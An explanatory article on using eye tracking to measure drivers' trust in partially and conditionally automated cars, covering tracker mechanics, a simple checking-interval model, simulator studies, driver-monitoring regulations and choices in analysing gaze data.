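# Eye tracking as a measure of trust in automated driving and decision aids

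## Trust, monitoring and what an eye tracker records

Eye tracking records where a person looks, usually with a camera aimed at the eyes. Researchers use it to estimate people's trust in automated systems, especially cars that drive themselves for part of a journey and decision aids, which warn or advise a person who then decides what to do. They reason that someone who trusts a system has less need to check it, and that people do much of their checking with their eyes. If this is right, researchers can learn something about a person's trust without asking about it.

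Trusting automation too much or too little can cause harm. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe too little trust in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Measuring trust while people use a system could reveal either problem early.

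### Trust, reliance and monitoring

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, here an automated system, will help a person reach her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Most later research on automation uses this definition. Uncertainty and vulnerability matter in study design because, as Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a person who risks nothing, or who knows exactly what the system will do, does not need to trust it.

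A driver on a motorway lets her car steer and hold its speed. When her passenger asks, she says she trusts it. She leaves the system switched on and keeps watching the road.

Her answer to the passenger is her stated trust, a report of an attitude that nobody else can observe. Leaving the car in control is reliance, which means acting on a system, whether by letting it run or by following its advice. Watching the road is monitoring: looking at the road, at the automation's display or at the raw data to check how the system is doing. (With a warning aid, the raw data are the readings from which the warning comes.)

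Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They explain the gap with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Kohn and colleagues note that busy people may leave automation in charge because they have no attention to spare, whatever they think of it. The motorway driver may be watching because she doubts the car, or because she is following the instructions in the owner's manual.

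Many researchers divide a driver's trust into three layers that differ in how long they last, following a model that Hoff and Bashir published in 2015. Dispositional trust is her general tendency to trust automation before she meets any particular system, and it varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust is her trust at one moment, and it depends on factors such as the weather, the manoeuvre and her confidence in her own driving. Learned trust comes from what she knows of the system, at first from manuals and reputation and later from using it.

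*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), by university and industry researchers, criticizes the model for not clearly separating situational from learned trust. It also describes a road study that shows how learned trust forms. Fifteen drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and was stable after the fifth. A gaze recording from a single drive therefore captures a driver at one point in this process, combined with the effects of her disposition and the situation at the time.

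Designers want trust to be well calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do, rather than simply high. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Gaze can at best show how much a person trusts the system. Researchers have to establish separately how well the car copes with fog or a motorway exit.

### What the driver has to watch

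Whether a driver should be looking at the road depends on the kind of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually used to classify driving automation, sorts it into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive everywhere). The standard excludes systems that only inform or warn the driver, since they take over none of the driving.

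Level 2 and Level 3 matter most for research on gaze. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, sums up the driver's role in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor". The driver should keep her eyes on the road even when she isn't steering or using the pedals.

At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all of the driving within certain conditions, and the driver no longer has to watch the road (*Trust in automated vehicles*). She may watch a film or answer messages, which researchers call non-driving tasks. When the car reaches something it cannot handle, such as a work zone, it issues a takeover request, and she then has to drive ("When the feature requests, you must drive", in PAVE's 2026 handout on the SAE levels). At Levels 4 and 5, the car does not depend on her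 to take over.

The same glance at the road can thus mean different things. A driver in a Level 2 car should watch the road even if she trusts the system completely. In a Level 3 car she is free not to look, so her glances at the road are voluntary and can tell a researcher more about her trust. This distinction is becoming harder to apply on real roads. According to Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, carmakers are now concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. "Level 2+" is an industry label, not an SAE level, and the driver must still supervise the car however capable it seems.

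### How an eye tracker works

Most eye trackers today are video-based. Small lamps shine infrared light at the eye while a camera films it. *RELAY*, a test of one tracker with an artificial eye, describes the common arrangement, in which the pupil appears dark because the eye absorbs most of the light that enters it. The cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, reflects the lamp as a bright spot. Software finds the centres of the pupil and the spot in each image. *A Systematic Review of Visualization Techniques and Analysis Tools for Eye-Tracking* explains that their relative position indicates where the person is looking. The cameras may sit on a screen, inside a virtual-reality headset or in a pair of glasses.

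The software must translate positions in the camera image into positions in the world. The person looks at a series of markers at known locations, and the software uses the images of her eye to fit the translation to her. The number of markers ranges from one to thirteen, depending on the system. Researchers also call this step calibration, but it is unrelated to trust calibration. Often the person then looks at a second round of markers as a test. The tracker's inaccuracy is the average distance between these markers and the estimated gaze.

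Hooge, Hessels and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracker calibration*, put that inaccuracy at about half a degree for trackers that use the pupil. Half a degree is about 7 millimetres on a display 80 centimetres from the eye, and a little over 40 centimetres on a car 50 metres ahead. A tracker with errors of this size can still tell whether a driver is looking at a tablet or the windshield, but it can mistake one dashboard symbol for its neighbour.

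The errors can also grow during a recording. When a pupil widens or narrows, its centre may shift within the eye, and the tracker then records a gaze movement that did not happen. Hooge and colleagues asked three experienced participants to keep their eyes on one spot while the screen around it switched between white and black. The estimated gaze shifted by 1.5 to 3 degrees, and 3 degrees on that dashboard display is about 4 centimetres. In a separate task, one participant's pupil shrank from about 5.5 to 3.6 millimetres under constant light. The participants sat in a darkened room with their heads on a chin rest, whereas drivers pass in and out of shade and can move their heads freely. A researcher who wants to separate looks at a display from looks at the road just above it therefore needs some margin between the two.

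An eye tracker's raw output is a list of gaze positions. The tracker that Hooge and colleagues used recorded a thousand a second. Software sorts these positions into fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one spot, and saccades, which are the quick movements between fixations. *Gaze and Eye Tracking*, a review of gaze tracking in driver assistance, gives a typical minimum of 80 to 100 milliseconds for a fixation, and some researchers set the threshold at 120.

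To study monitoring, the researcher also has to divide the scene into areas of interest, such as the windshield, the mirrors and a tablet. A glance is an unbroken period of looking within one of these areas, and may contain one or more fixations. A driver who reads half a page on the tablet, looks up at the road and goes back to reading has made two glances at the tablet and one at the windshield, though she may have made fifty fixations.

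Researchers choose how finely to divide the scene. Schnebelen, Charron and Mars (2021), in *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, used 13 areas and calculated the share of time that drivers spent looking at each. They wanted to work out from gaze alone whether a person was driving manually or letting the car drive. People in an automated car typically look less at the centre of the road and more widely around the scene than people who are steering. Part of any change in gaze under automation may therefore come from no longer having to steer rather than from trust.

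All of this equipment records where the eyes point, which may differ from what the person is thinking about or noticing. A driver can stare at the car in front while planning dinner, or notice its brake lights from the corner of her eye while looking at her phone. The same problem arises in commercial aviation, where trainers turned to eye tracking as a primary tool for judging how well pilots monitor their instruments after failures of attention contributed to safety events. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, consider the tool useful but warn against relying on it alone.

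### From less looking to more trust

Researchers assume that a person who trusts a system more will check it less, so they infer a rise in trust from a fall in monitoring. This means reasoning from behaviour back to attitude, the reverse of the chain that Lee and See describe, and the inference can be wrong when something other than trust affects behaviour. Researchers use it anyway, largely because of the weaknesses of the alternative.

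Researchers can also ask people how much they trust a system. In a search of the literature, Kohn and colleagues found thirty ways of measuring trust in automation. The most common was a scale that a study's researchers had made up themselves, often a single question. A questionnaire usually interrupts the task, which can change how people perform it, so researchers give questionnaires only now and then and miss what happens in between. Waiting until the end avoids the interruption, but people may misremember or give biased answers. Whenever the question is asked, the answer also depends on how well people can judge their own trust.

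Unlike a questionnaire, an eye tracker records throughout the drive, on a scale of milliseconds, without requiring the driver to stop or reflect. A loss of trust that lasted ten seconds, for instance after a clumsy lane change, could show up in the driver's glances but be over before she filled in a questionnaire.

Eye tracking has less of an advantage over questionnaires than it seems to, because some researchers ask people only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same, a question that takes a moment to answer and can be repeated often. Gaze also needs more interpretation than an answer does. Kohn and colleagues stress that a look at the automation counts as evidence only while trust is at issue, and that the method suits tasks in which the automation or its work occupies a distinct part of the view. They recommend using eye tracking to support questionnaires and observed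 behaviour, not to replace them.

The idea is older than research on automated cars. Muir and Moray (1996) reported two experiments with a simulated milk-pasteurizing plant in *Trust in automation. Part II*. Lee (2020) rebuilt the simulation and described it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius went on to the output vat, cooler milk returned to the start, and hotter milk burned and went to waste. The operator tried to pasteurize as much as possible and could run the pump by hand or leave it on automatic.

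Muir and Moray asked the operators to rate their trust and found that the ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took manual control when they didn't. Later gaze research is based on the finding that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

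The link between trust and monitoring has had less scrutiny than its influence might suggest. Lee repeated the original experiment with 12 students and could not reproduce another of its results, the order in which different aspects of trust develop. None of Lee's five hypotheses concerned monitoring, so the replication is not evidence for or against the link.

A pasteurizing plant also differs from an automated car in that its operators had a process to run and good reason to keep watching it, while a driver whose car is in control may be doing something else, such as watching a film. Hergeth and colleagues applied the idea to automated driving in 2016. In their simulator study, drivers who reported more trust tended to look up from a non-driving task less often.

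## Choosing a task in which trust can change where people look

Hergeth and colleagues could expect trust to affect glances because their drivers had something to look at besides the road. In many driving tasks there is nothing else to look at, so drivers will probably watch the road however much they trust the car. Drivers who hear a warning whenever they look away will also learn to keep their eyes on the road. In either case, eye-tracking data can be accurate and still show very little about trust.

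### Why trust should reduce checking

The following model is only an illustration of what a suitable task needs. A driver is watching a video while her car drives. She believes that hazards the car will miss arrive at an average rate of λ per second. For each second she is late in discovering one, she loses c, in whatever units she cares about. Each time she looks up, she loses k because she misses part of the video.

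Suppose she looks up every T seconds. A hazard can arrive at any moment between two checks, so on average she discovers it T/2 seconds late, at a cost of cT/2. With λ hazards per second, late discoveries cost her λcT/2 per second. She also makes 1/T checks per second, which cost her k/T. Her total loss per second is therefore

λcT/2 + k/T

If she waits too long between checks, late discoveries dominate the total. If she checks too often, she barely sees the video. The loss is smallest where the slope of the expression is zero, which happens when λc/2 = k/T². Solving for T gives her best interval:

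T = √(2k/(λc))

The table gives examples. A rate of 0.01 means the car misses one hazard every 100 seconds, which would be unacceptable in a real car but keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Situation | λ | c | k | Best interval | Checks per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 50 | 1 | 2 seconds | 30 |
| More trust in the car | 0.0025 | 50 | 1 | 4 seconds | 15 |
| More absorbing video | 0.01 | 50 | 4 | 4 seconds | 15 |
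| More trust, but higher stakes | 0.0025 | 200 | 1 | 2 seconds | 30 |

If a driver's interval doubles from 2 to 4 seconds, a researcher cannot tell whether the driver trusts the car more or has reached a more interesting part of the video. If the driver's trust grows just as the car turns into a street full of cyclists, the interval may not change. Gaze measures only the ratio k/(λc), and trust affects only one of its three terms. To attribute a change in gaze to trust, the researcher has to hold the other two terms steady or measure them separately.

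Because the frequency of checks varies with the square root of the driver's believed rate of missed hazards, that rate has to fall to a quarter before she checks half as often. If it falls by a fifth, her interval grows only from 2 seconds to about 2.2, and she makes about 27 checks per minute instead of 30. Such a small difference is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in a person's glances. A study with few drivers therefore needs either a large change in trust or long recordings.

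The model is greatly simplified. Its driver checks at regular intervals, her checks take no time, and hazards are equally likely everywhere on the route. A real driver looks up when the car brakes or a junction comes into view. The model also reduces trust, which is an attitude, to a single belief about the car.

The factors in the checking model also appear in established accounts of visual sampling. In the 1960s John Senders studied how people divide their gaze among several instruments and argued that they look more often at one whose readings change quickly, because what they last saw there goes out of date sooner. Christopher Wickens and colleagues later developed the SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value, to predict where pilots and other operators look. Expectancy corresponds roughly to λ and value to c. The appeal of the video enters SEEV as the value of looking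 at the tablet, and effort is the work of moving the eyes and head. Salience has no counterpart in the checking model. A flashing light attracts the eyes whether or not the driver trusts the car, so researchers studying trust should keep such lights out of the scene or make them the same for everyone.

### What the task needs

The driver must be free to look away, because the formula describes an interval that she chooses. If an instruction or an alarm sets the interval, her glances mostly show how well she complies.

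She also needs something else to look at. Without the video, she loses almost nothing by checking the road. If k is 0.01 rather than 1, the best interval between checks is 0.2 seconds at the starting point and 0.4 seconds after the same increase in trust as before. Both amount to watching the road continuously, so eye tracking will not show a useful difference between them.

Finally, she must have something to lose. If c, the loss from discovering a hazard late, is zero, she has no reason to check, even in a car that she distrusts completely. This is a common weakness of simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. Kohn and colleagues list ways that researchers have added stakes outside driving, such as performance bonuses for operators of a simulated pasteurizing plant and the risk of a simulated attack for people who used an aid to plan convoy routes. The stakes must also depend on what the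 person does, because c is zero for someone who could have done nothing about the hazard even if they had discovered it sooner.

The choice of non-driving task is a compromise, because a dull task leaves drivers watching the road out of boredom, while a very absorbing one may keep them from looking up at all and also affects the trust that the researcher wants to measure. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes non-driving tasks as a possible barrier to trust calibration, because drivers busy with them do not see how the car behaves. A driver who never looks up during a difficult merge, for example, learns little from it. To record changes in trust, a study needs drivers to notice the events that should cause those changes.

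Those events also need to vary. The same paper argues that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the number of different situations encountered rather than by kilometres, since someone who has only seen the car hold its lane on a motorway is still a novice, even after many hours. A long, uneventful drive may therefore change trust less than a short one with a roundabout, a cyclist and a lane closure.

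### Conditional automation, partial automation and passengers

Conditional automation suits this kind of measurement best because the driver may do other things but still has a reason to check. If the car misses something, she can take over, so she benefits from noticing early.

Because the car issues takeover requests, λ covers only the hazards that the car misses without issuing one. A driver who is sure that the requests will always come in time has no reason to look up. The drawback is that she already looks up so rarely that her glances could not reveal small changes in her trust.

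With partial automation, the driver still has to watch the road. If she looks at her phone instead, she may trust the car, but she may also be careless or in a hurry to answer a message.

Passengers are free to look wherever they like, have phones and scenery to look at, and can get hurt in real traffic. In these respects they seem to be in a better position, but they can't brake. Spotting a hazard early therefore does them little good, except perhaps when a human is driving and they can shout a warning.

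Strauch, Mühl and colleagues (2019) studied such passengers in *Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective* and found only a modest connection between gaze and trust. Each passenger rode once with a human driver and once in an autonomous car. The researchers ran this comparison in real traffic and again in a simulator, where they also varied the driving style. They collected trust ratings and sorted the passengers' fixations by whether they fell on safety-relevant regions, such as the road and the steering wheel.

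The passengers looked at safety-relevant regions more often in critical situations than during ordinary driving, as the checking model predicts. They also did so more often in the autonomous car than with the human driver, particularly in real traffic. Yet rated trust differed between the two mainly in the simulator, where passengers trusted the automation less than a driver they believed to be human. Driving style in the simulator changed trust ratings but not gaze, so eye tracking alone would not have detected its effect on trust.

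Strauch and colleagues also report that the correlations between safety-relevant looking and trust ratings were smaller than those in recent studies of drivers. They compared correlations across separate studies rather than testing drivers and passengers in one experiment, so differences in routes, cars or questionnaires could account for some of the gap. The result still fits the argument about stakes, and it is a reason to recheck a measure used with drivers before applying it to robotaxi users. Passengers may also have looked at the autonomous car's steering wheel simply because a wheel that turns by itself is interesting.

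### Repeated drives through a simulated city

Partial automation may be a poor setting for measuring trust from gaze, but many people now own cars with it. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) write that about 28% of the vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 had partial automation. They ran two simulator studies at the Technical University of Munich to find out how trust and monitoring develop as people get used to such a car in a city.

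Twenty-two people took part in the first study and 23 others in the second. Most were men, and the average age was in the mid to late twenties. Each person drove the same 25-minute commuting route five times, with one or two days between drives. The researchers asked them to imagine that they were going home after a busy day, to make the journey as comfortable as possible and to behave naturally. They had a tablet with a quiz, a radio and videos within reach, and a holder for their own phone. But before every drive, the experimenter reminded them that they were responsible for monitoring the car and its surroundings.

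In the first study, the car handled everything correctly until near the end of the last drive. It stopped at traffic lights, gave way to pedestrians and obeyed road signs. In the second study, the car reached a system limit five times per drive, for example at certain left turns, in heavy rain or behind a postal van. Each time, it issued a takeover request with a message and a sound, and the automation switched off four seconds later.

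Nkusi and colleagues had two opposing reasons to expect these limits to affect monitoring. Drivers might see that the car could not cope with everything and watch it more closely, or they might conclude that it would always warn them in time and watch it less. A takeover request can likewise raise or lower λ in the checking model, because it shows both that the car has limits and that it can detect them.

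Drivers in both studies could take their hands off the wheel, but a driver monitoring system tracked their eyes. It gave increasingly urgent warnings if a driver looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30. If one long look away had triggered the warnings, the driver could stop them by looking back at the road for 0.2 seconds. If several shorter looks had triggered them, the driver had to watch the road for 2 seconds.

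#### Trust

The researchers measured stated trust with a questionnaire before and after each drive. In the first study, trust before the drive was higher on the fourth and fifth days than on the first, and the effect was large. Ratings after the drive did not change reliably over the five days. Trust tended to rise a little during a drive and drop back before the next one, except on the last day, when the car failed and trust fell.

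The people who met system limits trusted the car less overall, averaging 3.21 on the questionnaire against 3.54 in the other group. Nkusi and colleagues attribute this to the limits, but the people who met limits already trusted the car less before the first drive. The way trust changed from drive to drive also did not differ reliably between the groups. The two groups took part several months apart, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so some of the gap may come from who signed up for each study or from what participants had read about the car beforehand.

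#### Gaze

Eye tracking showed that drivers spent around 20% of the time looking away from the road while the automation was on, in every drive of both studies. This share did not reliably change as people gained experience or differ between the two groups. A researcher using this measure alone would conclude that trust had neither grown over the week nor differed between the groups, whereas the questionnaires showed both the growth and the difference.

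More detailed measures gave less consistent results. In the first study, individual looks away from the road tended to get longer from the first drive to the fourth. In the fifth drive they shortened again to resemble those of the second, perhaps because people expected a surprise in the final session. In the second study they lengthened only slightly. This is roughly what one would expect if drivers who never saw the car have difficulty became more relaxed. But the researchers compared the distributions visually and did not test the differences statistically, so another study would need to test the pattern.

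How much drivers looked at the instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel, did differ reliably. The cluster shows the speed and whether the automation is on, so a driver who looks there is checking the car. Drivers in the first study spent less time looking at it in the fourth drive than in the first. Across the two studies, the group that met system limits looked at it more. Both differences fit the expected link between gaze and trust, since trust was higher with more experience and lower in the group that met limits.

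This also shows a problem with the overall measure. Nkusi and colleagues counted only the windshield as road, so a look at the cluster counted as time off the road, just like a look at a video. Some drivers with the same 20% could be checking the car's display and mirrors while others were doing a quiz. If the total stays the same while drivers look at the cluster less often, they must be looking at something else instead.

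The difference between the groups may not be entirely due to trust, either. In the second study, the display showed a message four seconds before the automation switched off at each limit, and another for three seconds when it was switched on again. With five limits per drive, these messages were visible for about 35 seconds out of 25 minutes. Drivers would glance at them whether or not they trusted the automation, which could explain a difference of up to about two percentage points in the time spent looking at the cluster. A researcher could leave out the seconds around each message to isolate the checking that drivers chose to do.

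#### The final failure

About 19 minutes into the last drive, a construction barrier blocked the lane. A sign 50 metres before it set a speed limit of 10 km/h. The car did not respond to either. Its display still showed the automation as active, and no warning sounded. At 30 km/h, a driver had a little under six seconds between passing the sign and hitting the barrier.

| | No system limits before | System limits in every drive |
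|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of these, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

The drivers who had met system limits also reacted sooner. A randomly chosen driver from this group would react sooner than one from the other group about two times in three, although with so few drivers the true figure could be anywhere from just over half to about five in six. The drivers who had met limits had practised taking over up to 25 times in the preceding days, so lower trust is only one possible reason they reacted sooner.

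Two groups with nearly the same eyes-off-road time behaved differently when the car failed. Drivers in both groups looked at the windshield about four-fifths of the time on average, but some still came very close to the barrier. An average over a whole drive does not show where a particular driver was looking as the sign came into view.

### How enforced gaze can hide trust

Nkusi and colleagues suggest that the driver monitoring system may have kept the eyes-off-road time steady. The checking model shows how this could happen. With c at 50 and k at 1, a driver who expects 0.0016 missed hazards per second prefers to look up every 5 seconds. If her trust grows and she expects only 0.0004, she prefers to look up every 10. A warning after 5 seconds brings her eyes back to the road in both cases, so her gaze stays the same even though her trust has grown. Drivers who prefer intervals of 2 or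 4 seconds never trigger this warning, so the differences it hides are among the most trusting drivers, who are also the most likely to overtrust.

The limit of 10 seconds in any 30 affects many more people. Five looks of two seconds each are enough to reach it. A driver who watches a video in two-second looks has to look at the road for about four seconds after each one to stay within the limit, even if she feels half a second is enough. She can still choose to divide her 10 seconds into a few long looks or many short ones. That could be why the length of single looks seemed to change in the first study while the total did not.

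This explanation is less certain because drivers looked away for only a fifth of the time on average, while the rule allows up to a third. Most drivers were therefore not constantly at the limit, though some may have kept a safety margin to avoid setting off the alarm. They may also have watched the road because the experimenter had just told them to, or because city traffic required it. Nkusi and colleagues had no group that drove without gaze warnings, so their data cannot separate these explanations. They did record the warning stage throughout each drive. Counting how often each driver triggered a warning, and how many looks away ended just short of 5 seconds, would help show whether the limits were restricting how long drivers looked away.

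Earlier field trials that Nkusi and colleagues cite offer some indirect support. Over four weeks, drivers who used partial automation became more likely to be distracted or to take their hands off the wheel while it was on. Their cars dated from 2017 and had older methods of driver monitoring. But they drove on motorways and similar roads, where looking away is easier than in a city, so the difference in monitoring systems is not the only possible explanation.

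Enforcing attention with warnings may also make the remaining looks a less reliable measure of trust. A driver who looks up unprompted presumably wants to check the road, but one who looks up to silence an alarm may do so for only a fifth of a second and take in very little. Counting both kinds of look as monitoring will make trusting drivers appear more watchful than they are. Researchers who cannot turn the warnings off can at least record when they occur and separately analyse the looks that follow.

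### What regulators and safety raters now require

Drivers of real cars are becoming less free to choose where they look. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international regulation for approving partial automation, requires the car to prompt the driver to look back at the road within 5 seconds of looking away, at any speed above 10 km/h. If she does not, the car must escalate the prompt with a sound or vibration within 3 seconds, and within another 5 it must alert her to take control. If she still does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. The carmaker must also prevent a driver who has repeatedly failed to respond for that long from using the system again on the same trip.

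UNECE justifies these rules by assuming, as gaze research does, that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less. The rules are intended to prevent that drop in supervision, and to the extent that they succeed, they also remove the change in gaze that a researcher wants to record.

The regulation also counts looking at the instrument panel as looking away from the driving task. A driver who studies the display for five seconds because she doubts that the automation is on gets the same warning as one reading a text message. Distrust can therefore look like distraction in data from the car's own monitoring system.

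Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets tighter limits. These limits are not law, but a carmaker that ignores them loses points, and 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement depend on driver monitoring. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) treats a single look away lasting 3 to 4 seconds as a long distraction. For cars that steer and control their speed, its *Assisted Driving* (2026) lets carmakers allow longer looks in undemanding conditions, but not when pedestrians or cyclists are present, for example. It also awards bonus points if the car locks the driver out of the assistance for the rest of the journey after three distractions within half an hour.

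| Rule | A single look away | Repeated short looks |
|---|---|---|
| UNECE, partial automation (2024 text) | Warning after 5 seconds at the latest | The carmaker must deal with them, but the text sets no number |
| Euro NCAP, ordinary driving | Counts as distraction after 3 to 4 seconds | 10 seconds in total within 30, or another method of detection |
| Euro NCAP, assisted driving | Up to half as long again, for example 4.5 seconds instead of 3 | As in ordinary driving |

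These limits still leave drivers some freedom. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, by the European Transport Safety Council, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Drivers can look away for longer than that before the car reacts, and differences in the length of looks between two seconds and the limit may still carry information about trust. A lower limit narrows this range. With a limit of 3 seconds, a driver who would prefer to look up every 2 seconds and one who would prefer to look up every 4 seconds end up only one second apart.

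The restrictions no longer apply only to automated driving. Evertiq's *Nya EU-krav gör förarövervakning obligatorisk i alla nya fordon* (2026) reports that since 7 July 2026, all new cars, trucks and buses sold in the EU have had to detect when the driver is visually distracted. In a new European car, warnings from these systems can therefore affect a manual drive used as a baseline. The technical rules for the warnings, in a document from the Council of the EU, require the system to return to normal operation whenever the driver starts the car, so a researcher who can switch it off has to do so before every drive.

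Older cars partly avoid this problem. Many partially automated cars already on the road check for hands on the steering wheel rather than eyes on the road, so a driver who keeps hold of the wheel can look away without a warning. She still has a duty to watch the road, and researchers can't ethically encourage her to look away on a public road. They can use these cars to observe what drivers already do, but a study that gives people a film to watch needs a simulator or a closed track.

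UNECE's rules are also changing quickly. In June 2026 its member countries adopted another set of amendments to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also records that, during the drafting, Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car were bringing assistance too close to automated driving. Researchers who compare gaze data from different cars need to know which version of the rules each car follows, because two drivers with equal trust may have had different limits on how long they could look away.

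In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council objects to relying on gaze, because a driver who faces the road may be thinking about something else. UNECE concedes in the introduction to Regulation 171 that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged. A driver who trusts her car too much may therefore respond to the warnings by daydreaming with her eyes on the road, and both the car and the researcher would record her as attentive.

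## Turning eye recordings into monitoring measures

A recording of a driver's gaze has to be reduced to a few numbers. At 120 gaze positions a second, an hour of driving produces 432,000. Researchers make several choices to turn these into a figure such as "12 glances per minute", and each choice can change the result.

Two imaginary drivers each spend 60 seconds watching a video on a tablet in a car with conditional automation. Driver A looks up at the road 12 times for 0.5 seconds each, and driver B looks up 3 times for 2 seconds each. Both spend 6 seconds, or 10% of the minute, looking at the road, but driver A looks up four times as often.

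Researchers can take most of their definitions from ISO 15007, *Road vehicles* (2020), the international standard for analysing where drivers look. ISO reviewed it in 2026 and confirmed it as current. The standard defines measures of looking, so researchers need to justify treating them as signs of trust.

### Calibrating and checking the tracker

Glasses, make-up and loose hair can block the camera's view of the eye. ISO therefore suggests that researchers may need to ask participants in advance to wear contact lenses or tie their hair back.

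The researcher then calibrates the tracker and tests its accuracy. In their simulator study, *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, Tang, Lu and You (2026) calibrated with nine markers and aimed for an average error below 0.8 degrees, which is about 11 millimetres on a display 80 centimetres away.

Nkusi and colleagues checked the calibration before and after every drive. The second check can show that the tracker's accuracy has changed, but not when. If the recorded gaze is 2 degrees too low after a 25-minute drive, the error may have affected only the last minute or nearly the whole recording. Brief checks during the drive help narrow down when the error began. For example, the researcher could ask the driver to look at a sticker on the dashboard while the car waits at a red light.

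Software usually assigns gaze positions to areas automatically, and it can make mistakes. ISO includes a check of 5% of the data before the statistical analysis. To test automated analysis, it uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of codes agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and the software each code 10% of driver A's minute as "road", and they agree 94% of the time. By chance they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so kappa is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. The agreement is high largely because driver A spends most of the minute looking at the tablet, even though the software missed 1.8 of the 6 seconds that the person coded as road.

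### Drawing areas of interest

ISO defines an area of interest as an area the researcher has chosen in advance. It should be no smaller than the tracker can resolve, which is typically half a degree. Researchers may still combine areas later. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) started with ten areas, then merged the four on the windshield into one and the four on a tablet into another.

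Merging areas barely affects total looking time but changes the number of glances. A driver who looks at the roadside and then at the lane ahead makes two glances if these are separate areas, and one if they are merged. A researcher therefore has to recount the glances after merging, because adding up the old counts gives too many.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as road. ISO excludes looks at the rear-view mirror from the road ahead and asks researchers to list which areas they count as on or off the road. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) counted all three simulator screens as road. The driving view on those screens also showed the car's speed and whether the automation was on. Nkusi and colleagues' simulator showed this information in the instrument cluster, which they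 counted as off the road. A nervous driver who kept checking that the automation was on would therefore seem more watchful in the first study and less watchful in the second.

Suppose driver B also looks at the instrument cluster six times, for one second each, and three of these looks come directly after a look at the road. If only the road counts as monitoring, she makes 3 glances and her ratio is 10%. If the cluster counts too, her ratio is 20%, and she makes 9 glances if the researcher keeps the two areas separate or 6 if they are merged. Reporting the road, the mirrors and the automation's display separately lets readers choose which to combine.

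Tracking errors matter most near the border between two areas. If driver B looks at the bottom of the windshield, the recorded gaze may stray into the cluster for 0.15 seconds in the middle of each look. This splits each look in two, so her 3 road glances become 6, while her ratio falls only from 10% to about 9%. The margin between the two areas should be at least as wide as the tracker's error, and the researcher can ignore brief excursions into it.

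Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, point out that an area fixed straight ahead of the car does not follow the road around a bend. A driver who looks left into a left-hand bend then counts as looking off the road. Using the whole windshield as the area largely avoids this error but also counts a look at a shop window as monitoring.

### Detecting fixations

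One common method groups successive gaze positions into a fixation if they stay close together for long enough. Tang and colleagues required them to stay within 100 pixels, on a screen 2,560 pixels wide, for at least 80 milliseconds. Nkusi and colleagues set the minimum at 100 milliseconds, and Petersen and colleagues at 120.

Both of the longer limits have some support in the ISO standard. It gives 100 milliseconds as the shortest typical fixation, and it classes stays of up to 120 milliseconds in an area as "fly-throughs", in which the eyes only cross the area on their way to another. For example, a driver looking from the road to the instrument cluster may look across a head-up display without reading it.

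Suppose the tracker also records eight very short stays on the windshield by driver A, four of 90 milliseconds and four of 110. Her results then depend on the minimum:

| Minimum fixation | Road glances per minute | Share of time on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 20 | 11.3% |
| 100 milliseconds | 16 | 10.7% |
| 120 milliseconds | 12 | 10% |

The lowest minimum gives two-thirds more glances than the highest, but the share of time rises by little more than one percentage point. Comparing glance counts from papers with different minimums is therefore risky.

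The tracker's recording rate also affects which stays are counted. Cai and colleagues recorded 50 positions a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. At that rate, a stay of 110 milliseconds contains only five or six positions, and one missing position can determine whether the stay counts.

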